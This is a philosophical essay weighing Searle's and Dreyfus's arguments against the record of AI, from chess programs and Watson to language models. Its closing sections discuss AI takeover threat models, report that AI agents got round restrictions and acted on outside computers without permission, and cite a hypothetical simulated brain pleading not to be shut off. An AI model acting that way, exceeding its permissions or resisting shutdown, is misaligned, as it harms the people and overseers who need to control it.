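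Searle is right under this definition, and the dispute about whether the stroke involves "representation" is largely verbal. But Dreyfus was denying that the player has a mental state that specifies her goal and guides her arm, and the fact that she can succeed or fail does not show that she has one. A key can succeed or fail in opening a lock without representing anything. Searle would reply that his definition covers only things that already have intentionality, and that keys have purposes only because people give them purposes. Dreyfus, however, had proposed a kind of intentionality without content, and ruling it out by definition does not address his proposal.

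If an intention causes the stroke, as Searle claims, the player must actually be in some state that has conditions of success, because the conditions themselves cannot move an arm. His claim is therefore not a matter of definition. The only content he suggests is that she must make a perfect swing, or at least a better one, which is too thin to specify how her arm should move. He could say that her Background abilities handle the details, but then he would agree with Dreyfus that most of what controls the stroke represents nothing. If "right down to the ground" means that she also has an intention for each small correction, Searle needs to say what these intentions represent in more detail than "a better swing".

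Dreyfus also faces a difficulty, which Mabaquiao raises by asking what makes an action intentional if no intention causes it. He imagines a boxer who was not aware of his intentions during a fight but can explain afterwards what he was trying to do in each round. Dreyfus could say that the boxer's movements, unlike a reflex, were flexible and suited to the situation, and that the boxer recognises their purpose as his own. This seems a reasonable way to tell absorbed coping from a twitch, but it doesn't explain how the boxer knows what the purpose was.

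### People in an elevator

In *The primacy of phenomenology over logical analysis* (1999), Dreyfus discusses how people in an elevator move to a comfortable distance from each other. Nobody has taught them a rule in centimetres, and he thinks they move to reduce a tension, without any intention. Searle rejects this description. He says the passengers have no prior intention and may not even be aware of moving, but their movement is clearly intentional, unlike the contractions of the gut.

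Dreyfus also thought that the passengers were doing something more intelligent than digesting, so the comparison with the gut does not settle the matter. He proposed a third possibility, between a reflex and an action that an intention causes. Searle's own method is to ask what people would say. A passenger asked why she had just stepped to the left might answer that she was making room, which favours Searle, or that she hadn't noticed, which favours Dreyfus. In 1983 Searle had said that a conscious person always knows what she is doing, but he now concedes that she may do something intentionally without being aware of it. His position is consistent only if some intentions in action are unconscious.

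Searle and Dreyfus had a parallel dispute about money. Searle asked how people turn pieces of paper into dollar bills by collectively giving them a function. Dreyfus replied that people live in a meaningful world from the start and never encounter the bare paper first. Dreyfus also thought that social norms, such as how far apart to stand, are more basic than institutions like money. Searle objected that treating someone as a leader creates rights and duties, while standing at a certain distance does not.

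### Kelly's repair

Kelly agreed with Searle that logical analysis can discover conditions that experience does not reveal, but he thought that Searle had put them in the wrong place. Searle also held what he called the Connection Principle, according to which any unconscious mental state must be able, in principle, to become conscious. He had used it against theorists such as Noam Chomsky, who posited mental contents that nobody could ever become aware of. Kelly takes the principle to apply to everything that a mental state represents, which leads to an argument against Searle:

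1. A condition is part of what a mental state represents only if it could become conscious.
2. The causal condition could not become conscious.
3. So the causal condition is not part of what the state represents.

Searle had said that it was, for both perception and action.

Searle sometimes tried to avoid the conflict by denying the second premise. Suppose a woman can imagine a yellow Volkswagen so vividly that the image matches what she would see if the car were there. Searle argued that she would still feel that she was producing the image, which she doesn't feel when she sees a real car. Kelly replies that this shows only that seeing the car feels like something she is not causing, not that she feels the car causing it. In *The Phenomenological Illusion*, Searle says that people can bring the causal condition to consciousness indirectly, and he contrasts moving one's arm with having Penfield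 move it. That contrast helps him more, because a patient may well feel that he is not the one moving his arm. But Searle's condition is that the intention causes the movement, and it is doubtful that anybody feels that. He would do better to reject the first premise, since the Connection Principle, as he stated it, applies to whole mental states, not to each of their conditions.

Kelly suggests a simple repair, separating what a perception represents from what makes it a perception. The look of the truck belongs to the content, while the requirement that the truck cause the experience belongs to the definition of seeing and distinguishes it from hallucinating. Kelly proposes this for perception, but it works equally well for action. The player's intention would represent only the stroke, and the definition of an intentional action would require that the intention cause the movement. Searle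 could then keep his causal condition even though players don't experience their intentions as causes. Dreyfus could still deny that players represent the stroke.

### Know-how and stated knowledge

Masís mostly sides with Dreyfus and suggests that Searle accepts without objection the main idea behind expert systems, that know-how can be turned into stated knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the Background, which Searle defined, in words Masís himself quotes, as "nonrepresentational mental capacities". If people need such capacities to apply any statement, no set of statements can replace them all. Searle did think that philosophers could study the Background, and that they would have to use it to do so, just as people use their eyes to study the eye. But describing an ability does not turn the ability itself into stated knowledge. As Dreyfus had pointed out, a physicist who writes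 down how a cyclist balances has not turned balancing into a formula.

The suggestion may come from the word "propositional". Searle called the content of an intention propositional, meaning that it sets a condition for something to be the case, not that the person could put her skill into words.

Masís has a better point against Dreyfus's later claim that the background of action stops being a background as soon as anyone makes it explicit. Masís replies that Heidegger spent much of *Being and Time* describing this background, and that Dreyfus made it needlessly mysterious. Dreyfus also had trouble explaining how people get from absorbed coping to thinking and talking about what they are doing. Searle has less trouble with this, because on his view a player who starts to think about her stroke is only becoming conscious of an intention she already had.

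### The refrigerator light

It is difficult to find out whether someone absorbed in a skilled action had a particular intention at the time. Kelly considers a typist who means to write "food" and types "good". Afterwards she may say that she intended to type an f. Kelly thinks that if she was really absorbed, she had no such intention while she was typing, and is reading it back into the past. He compares this with a child who supposes that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the child looks.

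The comparison is a good reason not to assume that people always have the intentions they find when they stop to look. But it isn't evidence that they lack those intentions the rest of the time, since the child's mistake doesn't show that the light is off when the door is closed. The typist presumably wanted to write about food, and without some such aim it is hard to see why the g was a mistake, though she need not have had a separate intention for each letter.

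Reports of experience therefore cannot establish everything Dreyfus wanted. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) claimed that both learning and skilled action can be explained without representations in the mind or even in the brain. A player can say that she was not thinking of a goal, but she cannot tell whether her brain was representing one. Searle's charge of a phenomenological illusion is justified here. But Searle's own logical analysis cannot answer the question either, because it defines what would count as success, not how the brain achieves it. Gehrman and Schwenkler think Dreyfus is best understood as offering an alternative at least as plausible as the usual theory of action, rather than a refutation of it, and his evidence supports that more modest claim.

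Neuroscience has not settled the matter either. Searle and Kelly both cite David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who found that the visual processing that guides a person's hand is partly separate from conscious vision. Searle thinks this finding supports unconscious intentionality, while Kelly thinks it supports his view that objects draw actions directly out of people. Choosing between them would require knowing whether the processing that guides the hand represents a goal. Dreyfus hoped that neural networks would show how a system could acquire skills without representing goals.

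## What each argument predicted, and what has happened

Dreyfus gave reasons to expect certain kinds of program to fail, so the record of AI since the 1960s is evidence for or against his argument. Searle gave no such reasons. But both men made forecasts that went further than their arguments, and some were wrong.

### Searle on what machines could do

In an interview with Almond (2009), Searle said that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life. He thought it might be impossible to build one in practice but gave no reason, and he described telephone answering machines as small fragments of such a machine. Almond contrasted him with the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that brains depend on physics no computer can reproduce. If Penrose is right, a computer simulation of a brain would not behave like a brain, a failure Searle did not expect.

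Searle also had no reason to think less of a machine's output if the machine understood nothing. According to Quillette (2025), he held that a statement is true if it corresponds to how things are in a world that exists independently of what people say about it. On this view, whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the machine that produced it understands anything.

In October 2014 The New York Review of Books printed Searle's essay "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of books by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Nick Bostrom. Searle argued that anyone trying to build an artificial brain should care whether it is conscious, even if a computer can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess. He compared an artificial brain to an artificial heart. Engineers used computer models to design artificial hearts, but the heart itself has to pump blood, which it can do without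 muscle tissue. An artificial brain would likewise have to produce consciousness and not just model it. If Searle is right, better programs bring nobody closer to a machine that thinks. Progress in AI can't show whether he is right, because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

### Dreyfus's four kinds of task

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four classes, according to how far they depend on meaning and on the situation. His table, *Classification of Intelligent Activities*, includes these examples:

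| Class | How people learn it | Games | Other activities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associationistic | Innate, or by repetition | "Geography" | Word-by-word translation |
| Simple-formal | By rule | Tic-tac-toe, nim | Proving theorems by a mechanical procedure |
| Complex-formal | By rule and practice | Chess, go | Proving theorems without a mechanical procedure |
| Nonformal | From clear examples | Riddles | Translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns |

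In the game "Geography", each player names a place that begins with the last letter of the previous one, which takes only memory. A program can work through every possible game of tic-tac-toe. Chess also has clear rules, but it has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so a player has to see which moves are worth considering before working out where they lead. Dreyfus thought people pick out these moves through an overall sense of the position. He thought riddles and translation had no complete set of rules.

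In his 1965 report, Dreyfus wrote that programmers could handle only two of the four kinds of activity. He thought significant progress on the other two would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. He was wrong, since programs running on digital computers now translate ordinary prose fluently and recognise faces in bad light, and they have solved open problems in mathematics. The mathematical results are especially strong evidence against his view. A computer can check a finished proof mechanically, but no known mechanical procedure would find such a proof in any reasonable time. The program has to choose well among countless possible steps, and Dreyfus thought this took human intuition.

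Dreyfus was more careful in a later discussion of whether people would ever talk to computers in ordinary language. He said it was "not in principle impossible", but that there were good reasons to doubt that anyone would even get close with the techniques of the time. That forecast has held up better. People now talk to computers in ordinary language, but only because researchers changed their techniques.

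### Chess

In 1965 Dreyfus said that no computer yet played good chess, not that none ever would, and he enjoyed reporting that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A headline in a bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery referred to the ten-year-old and added, "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". When Dreyfus protested that he had never called computer chess impossible, Simon advised him to recover his sense of humour.

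Dreyfus's protest was fair, and losing one match to a new program did not refute what he had said about the old ones. But he had also thought that chess, among other activities, would have to wait for a different sort of computer, and that forecast failed. In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) describe how it traced the consequences of a move through 20 or more responses, and say this brute-force method is nothing like what people do. That is true, but Papert had been right to complain that Dreyfus ignored what much larger machines might do.

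Later programs come closer to Dreyfus's description of human players. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, explains that a chess program tunes its function for judging positions by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It ends up favouring kinds of position that no programmer told it to favour. Dreyfus had said in his table that chess takes both an overall sense of the position and detailed counting, and these programs have a version of each.

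### Neural networks and the body

Dreyfus thought better of neural networks than of programs made of rules. A simulated neural network consists of many simple units, joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit multiplies every signal x that it receives by the strength w of the connection, adds up the results and passes on an output:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here f is a simple function, such as one that leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. To train the network, a researcher gives it examples and gradually adjusts the strengths so that its outputs get closer to the right ones. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out, the builder doesn't need a theory of the subject or supply rules derived from one.

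In 2002 Dreyfus added that past cases change the connections in such a network, and so change how it responds to the next case, rather than being stored and looked up. He thought this was a good model of how practice changes what a skilled person sees.

He also warned that a network may group its examples by a likeness its trainer never thought of, since any two things are alike in countless ways. To learn human skills, it has to group things the way people do. Dreyfus suggested that people agree on what is alike because they have similar brains, their bodies lead them to meet things in a similar order (whatever is within reach comes early and often), and similar things satisfy them. A network with no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no feelings about success or failure would lack these advantages. He wrote that "the odds are overwhelming" against its learning to tell what is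 relevant in the human world, and that people would find it "hopelessly stupid".

By 2007 Dreyfus thought AI would need even more. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) reviewed several attempts to do without the stored descriptions of the world that symbolic AI relied on. Rodney Brooks at MIT had built robots that kept checking their sensors instead. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but the robots reacted only to fixed features of their surroundings, like ants, and learned nothing. He had higher hopes for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had programmed a model of how a rabbit's brain learns which smells matter. But what matters to an animal depends on its needs. So Dreyfus argued that to act intelligently among people, a program would need a detailed model of a body very like a human one, with its desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought computers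 containing such models "haven't a chance" of becoming real.

Dreyfus thought that optimists about AI kept committing what Bar-Hillel had called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success is the start of a path that leads all the way to human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus's example in 2007 was Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks began after his insect-like ones. It achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dreyfus returned to the fallacy in a 2012 paper. The warning was reasonable, since the early successes with toy blocks and checkers had not extended to everyday life. But the simple networks of the 1980s did lead, through much larger ones, to the systems of 2026.

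Driving is a good test of Dreyfus's views about the body, because it was one of his standard examples of skill. He thought that learners get beyond competence only if they are emotionally involved, relieved when they take a bend safely and shaken when they start to skid. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. They have a front and a back, and they sense the road, so they don't count against his claim that skill needs a body. But there is no reason to think that skidding upsets them, so if Dreyfus meant that machines too would need emotions to become skilled drivers, he was wrong.

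### Watson

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Searle responded in The Wall Street Journal with an article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". The blog post *Just FYI* reproduces the core of the article, which repeats the Chinese Room argument with boxes of Chinese symbols standing for Watson's database. Searle concludes that Watson has no way to get from symbols to meanings. His argument does not depend on how well Watson played.

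Kelly and Dreyfus responded in The New York Times. They conceded that AI had moved on from rules, that the old arguments against rules no longer applied, and that Watson was impressively good with puns and allusions. They based their case on one of its mistakes. In the category "U.S. Cities", the correct answer was the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

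David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, traced the mistake partly to Watson's training. Watson had learned that answers often don't belong to their category. Under "U.S. Cities", for example, a clue might be about what made Rochester grow, and the answer would be the Erie Canal. Watson therefore gave little weight to the fact that Toronto is not in the United States. A person sees immediately that the mismatch rules out Toronto but not the canal. Kelly and Dreyfus concluded that "past frequency is simply no guide to relevance". They thought people can tell what is relevant because things matter to them, and that nothing matters to a computer.

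This conclusion was too strong. Language models also learn from statistical patterns, though far subtler ones than Watson's, and they can usually infer from a clue's wording whether the answer should be a city. Past frequency can be a good guide to relevance if a program uses enough of the context.

### What language models show about Dreyfus

A language model is a large neural network that learns mainly by predicting how texts continue. For each point in a text, it estimates a probability for every possible next word:

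P(next word | all the words so far)

Its developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

Dreyfus thought betting on horses showed how hard it is to judge what is relevant. A bettor normally considers a horse's age, jockey, past results and competition. But it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, and an experienced bettor recognises this as soon as he hears about it. In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that this ability seems magical, since anything can be relevant to anything else. Present-day language models also have this ability. If someone mentions the allergy and says that goldenrod is in flower around the track, the model will identify the problem. It can also explain that the pen containing Little John's toy box was a playpen.

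The model's success supports Dreyfus in that nobody gave it a rule about goldenrod. Researchers spent decades trying to write common sense down, but programs acquired something like it only when researchers let networks learn from examples. Dreyfus thought people learned the activities in his nonformal class the same way.

A defender of rules might answer that a language model is still a program and that every step in it is exact arithmetic, so formal rules do reproduce the behaviour, consistent with the epistemological assumption. But these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about horses. Dreyfus could reply, as he did about equations for a nervous system, that this arithmetic is not what the people looking for rules had hoped to find.

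Language models are evidence against his 2002 forecast. They have no bodies and did not grow up among objects within reach, yet they are not hopelessly stupid. Dreyfus seems to have overlooked how much a network could learn from what people with bodies had written. People write about what they find similar, important or surprising, so a network has to learn many of the same similarities to predict their sentences. Developers also provide a substitute for shared satisfactions when they reward the answers that people prefer. Dreyfus may have been roughly right about the help a network needs, but wrong that it needs its own body to get that help.

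Dreyfus could object that the model only borrows its sense of relevance, as Schank's program did from the people who wrote its stories. But that program got stuck without the writers' help, whereas a language model can deal with situations nobody has described before. A borrowed sense of relevance that works in new situations is enough to refute his forecast, even if nothing matters to the model.

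Dreyfus's forecast might still hold in a narrower form. Language models still make some mistakes that a person would not, but these would support him only if they clustered in tasks that draw on bodily experience, such as judging how an object will feel or whether it will fit through a door. That pattern would be evidence that text is an imperfect substitute for a body.

### What language models show about Searle

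Searle's argument applies to a language model much as it did to Watson. The man in the room can do arithmetic as well as match shapes. He would need roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions to produce one word from a model with a hundred billion connection strengths. At one a second, this would take him more than six thousand years, and he still wouldn't know what the word meant. The argument is the same whether training or a programmer set the numbers in his rule book.

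The thought experiment is less persuasive on this scale, however, because it depends on readers imagining themselves as the man, and nobody can imagine doing arithmetic for six thousand years. His failure to understand is also even weaker evidence that the whole system doesn't understand, since he sees only one small sum at a time.

Language models matter more to Searle's other reason, that a formal system can be interpreted in many ways. A single short story about a hamburger might also be read as a record of stock trades, but it is much harder to find a second reading that fits everything a language model can write about hamburgers, cows, restaurants, prices and hunger. The connections among the symbols seem to rule out most interpretations. Searle could reply that more than one might still remain, and that even a unique interpretation might mean something only to the people who read the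 symbols, not to the machine.

Many models also take in pictures, so how they use the word "hamburger" depends partly on photographs of hamburgers. Fodor might have counted this as the right kind of causal connection. But as with the robot reply, the meaning would then not come from the program alone.

In the 2014 essay Searle relied more on his separate argument that computation depends on an interpreter. He wrote that when he adds two and two himself, the computation is real whatever anyone thinks, but a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that somebody can interpret as addition. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) calls this a semantic quibble. If circuits like these ever produce intelligence, it will hardly matter what people call the process.

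That reply assumes that arguing well is a sign of intelligence, which Searle would deny. But he had already made a more damaging concession. He told Almond that not just anything counts as running a given program, because the right causal relations have to hold among the machine's states. Those relations exist whether or not anyone interprets them, so a defender of strong AI can say that understanding depends on them. To answer this, Searle would have to return to the Chinese Room argument.

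### Does a dangerous machine need motives?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered in his review that this was "not a real danger", because such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that a malicious motive is worth worrying about only if it is real, and that it can't be real without consciousness. He did accept that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised.

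Bostrom's worry did not depend on malice. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that his definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who locates the danger in a machine that is very good at achieving an objective that people have specified badly. Suppose the state of the world depends on n variables and the objective mentions only k of them:

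maximise U(x₁, …, xₖ), where k < n

The machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values if this raises U even slightly. For example, a machine whose only objective is a factory's output might poison the river, without hating anyone, because nobody included the river in U.

Häggström grants Searle the Chinese Room argument and shows that Searle's conclusion about danger still doesn't follow. He uses "z-desire" for whatever functions as a desire in an unconscious machine. A chess program may develop a z-desire to put both its rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to, and its opponent has to deal with them whether or not the desire is real. Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable machine could not similarly form a z-desire to wipe out humanity. Searle can't easily deny this, because he had said that an unconscious machine could behave exactly like a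 human being, and that would include planning murders, as some people do.

Searle had also written that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies that he has this backwards, since the danger lies in the behaviour, and cites Google's efforts to make its self-driving cars safe. Searle's remark makes sense for attempts to build an artificial brain, which is what he was discussing, but a pedestrian's safety depends on how the car behaves. Searle himself held that the electrical changes in a computer are real whether or not anyone interprets them, so their effects on a car's brakes are real too.

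Designers do not foresee everything a trained system will do, which weakens another possible defence of Searle's forecast. He wrote that people design machines to behave as if they had a psychology, which suggests that any harm would come from the designer's intentions. But in 2026 developers reported that AI agents had got round restrictions and acted on outside computers without permission. People could see that this was a problem without knowing whether the agents really wanted to do it.

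Whether a machine has real mental states affects how people should treat it. Almond imagined a simulated brain that shouts, "Please don't turn me off!" The shouting would sound the same whether or not Searle is right, but turning the brain off would harm nobody if he is right and might kill someone if he is wrong.
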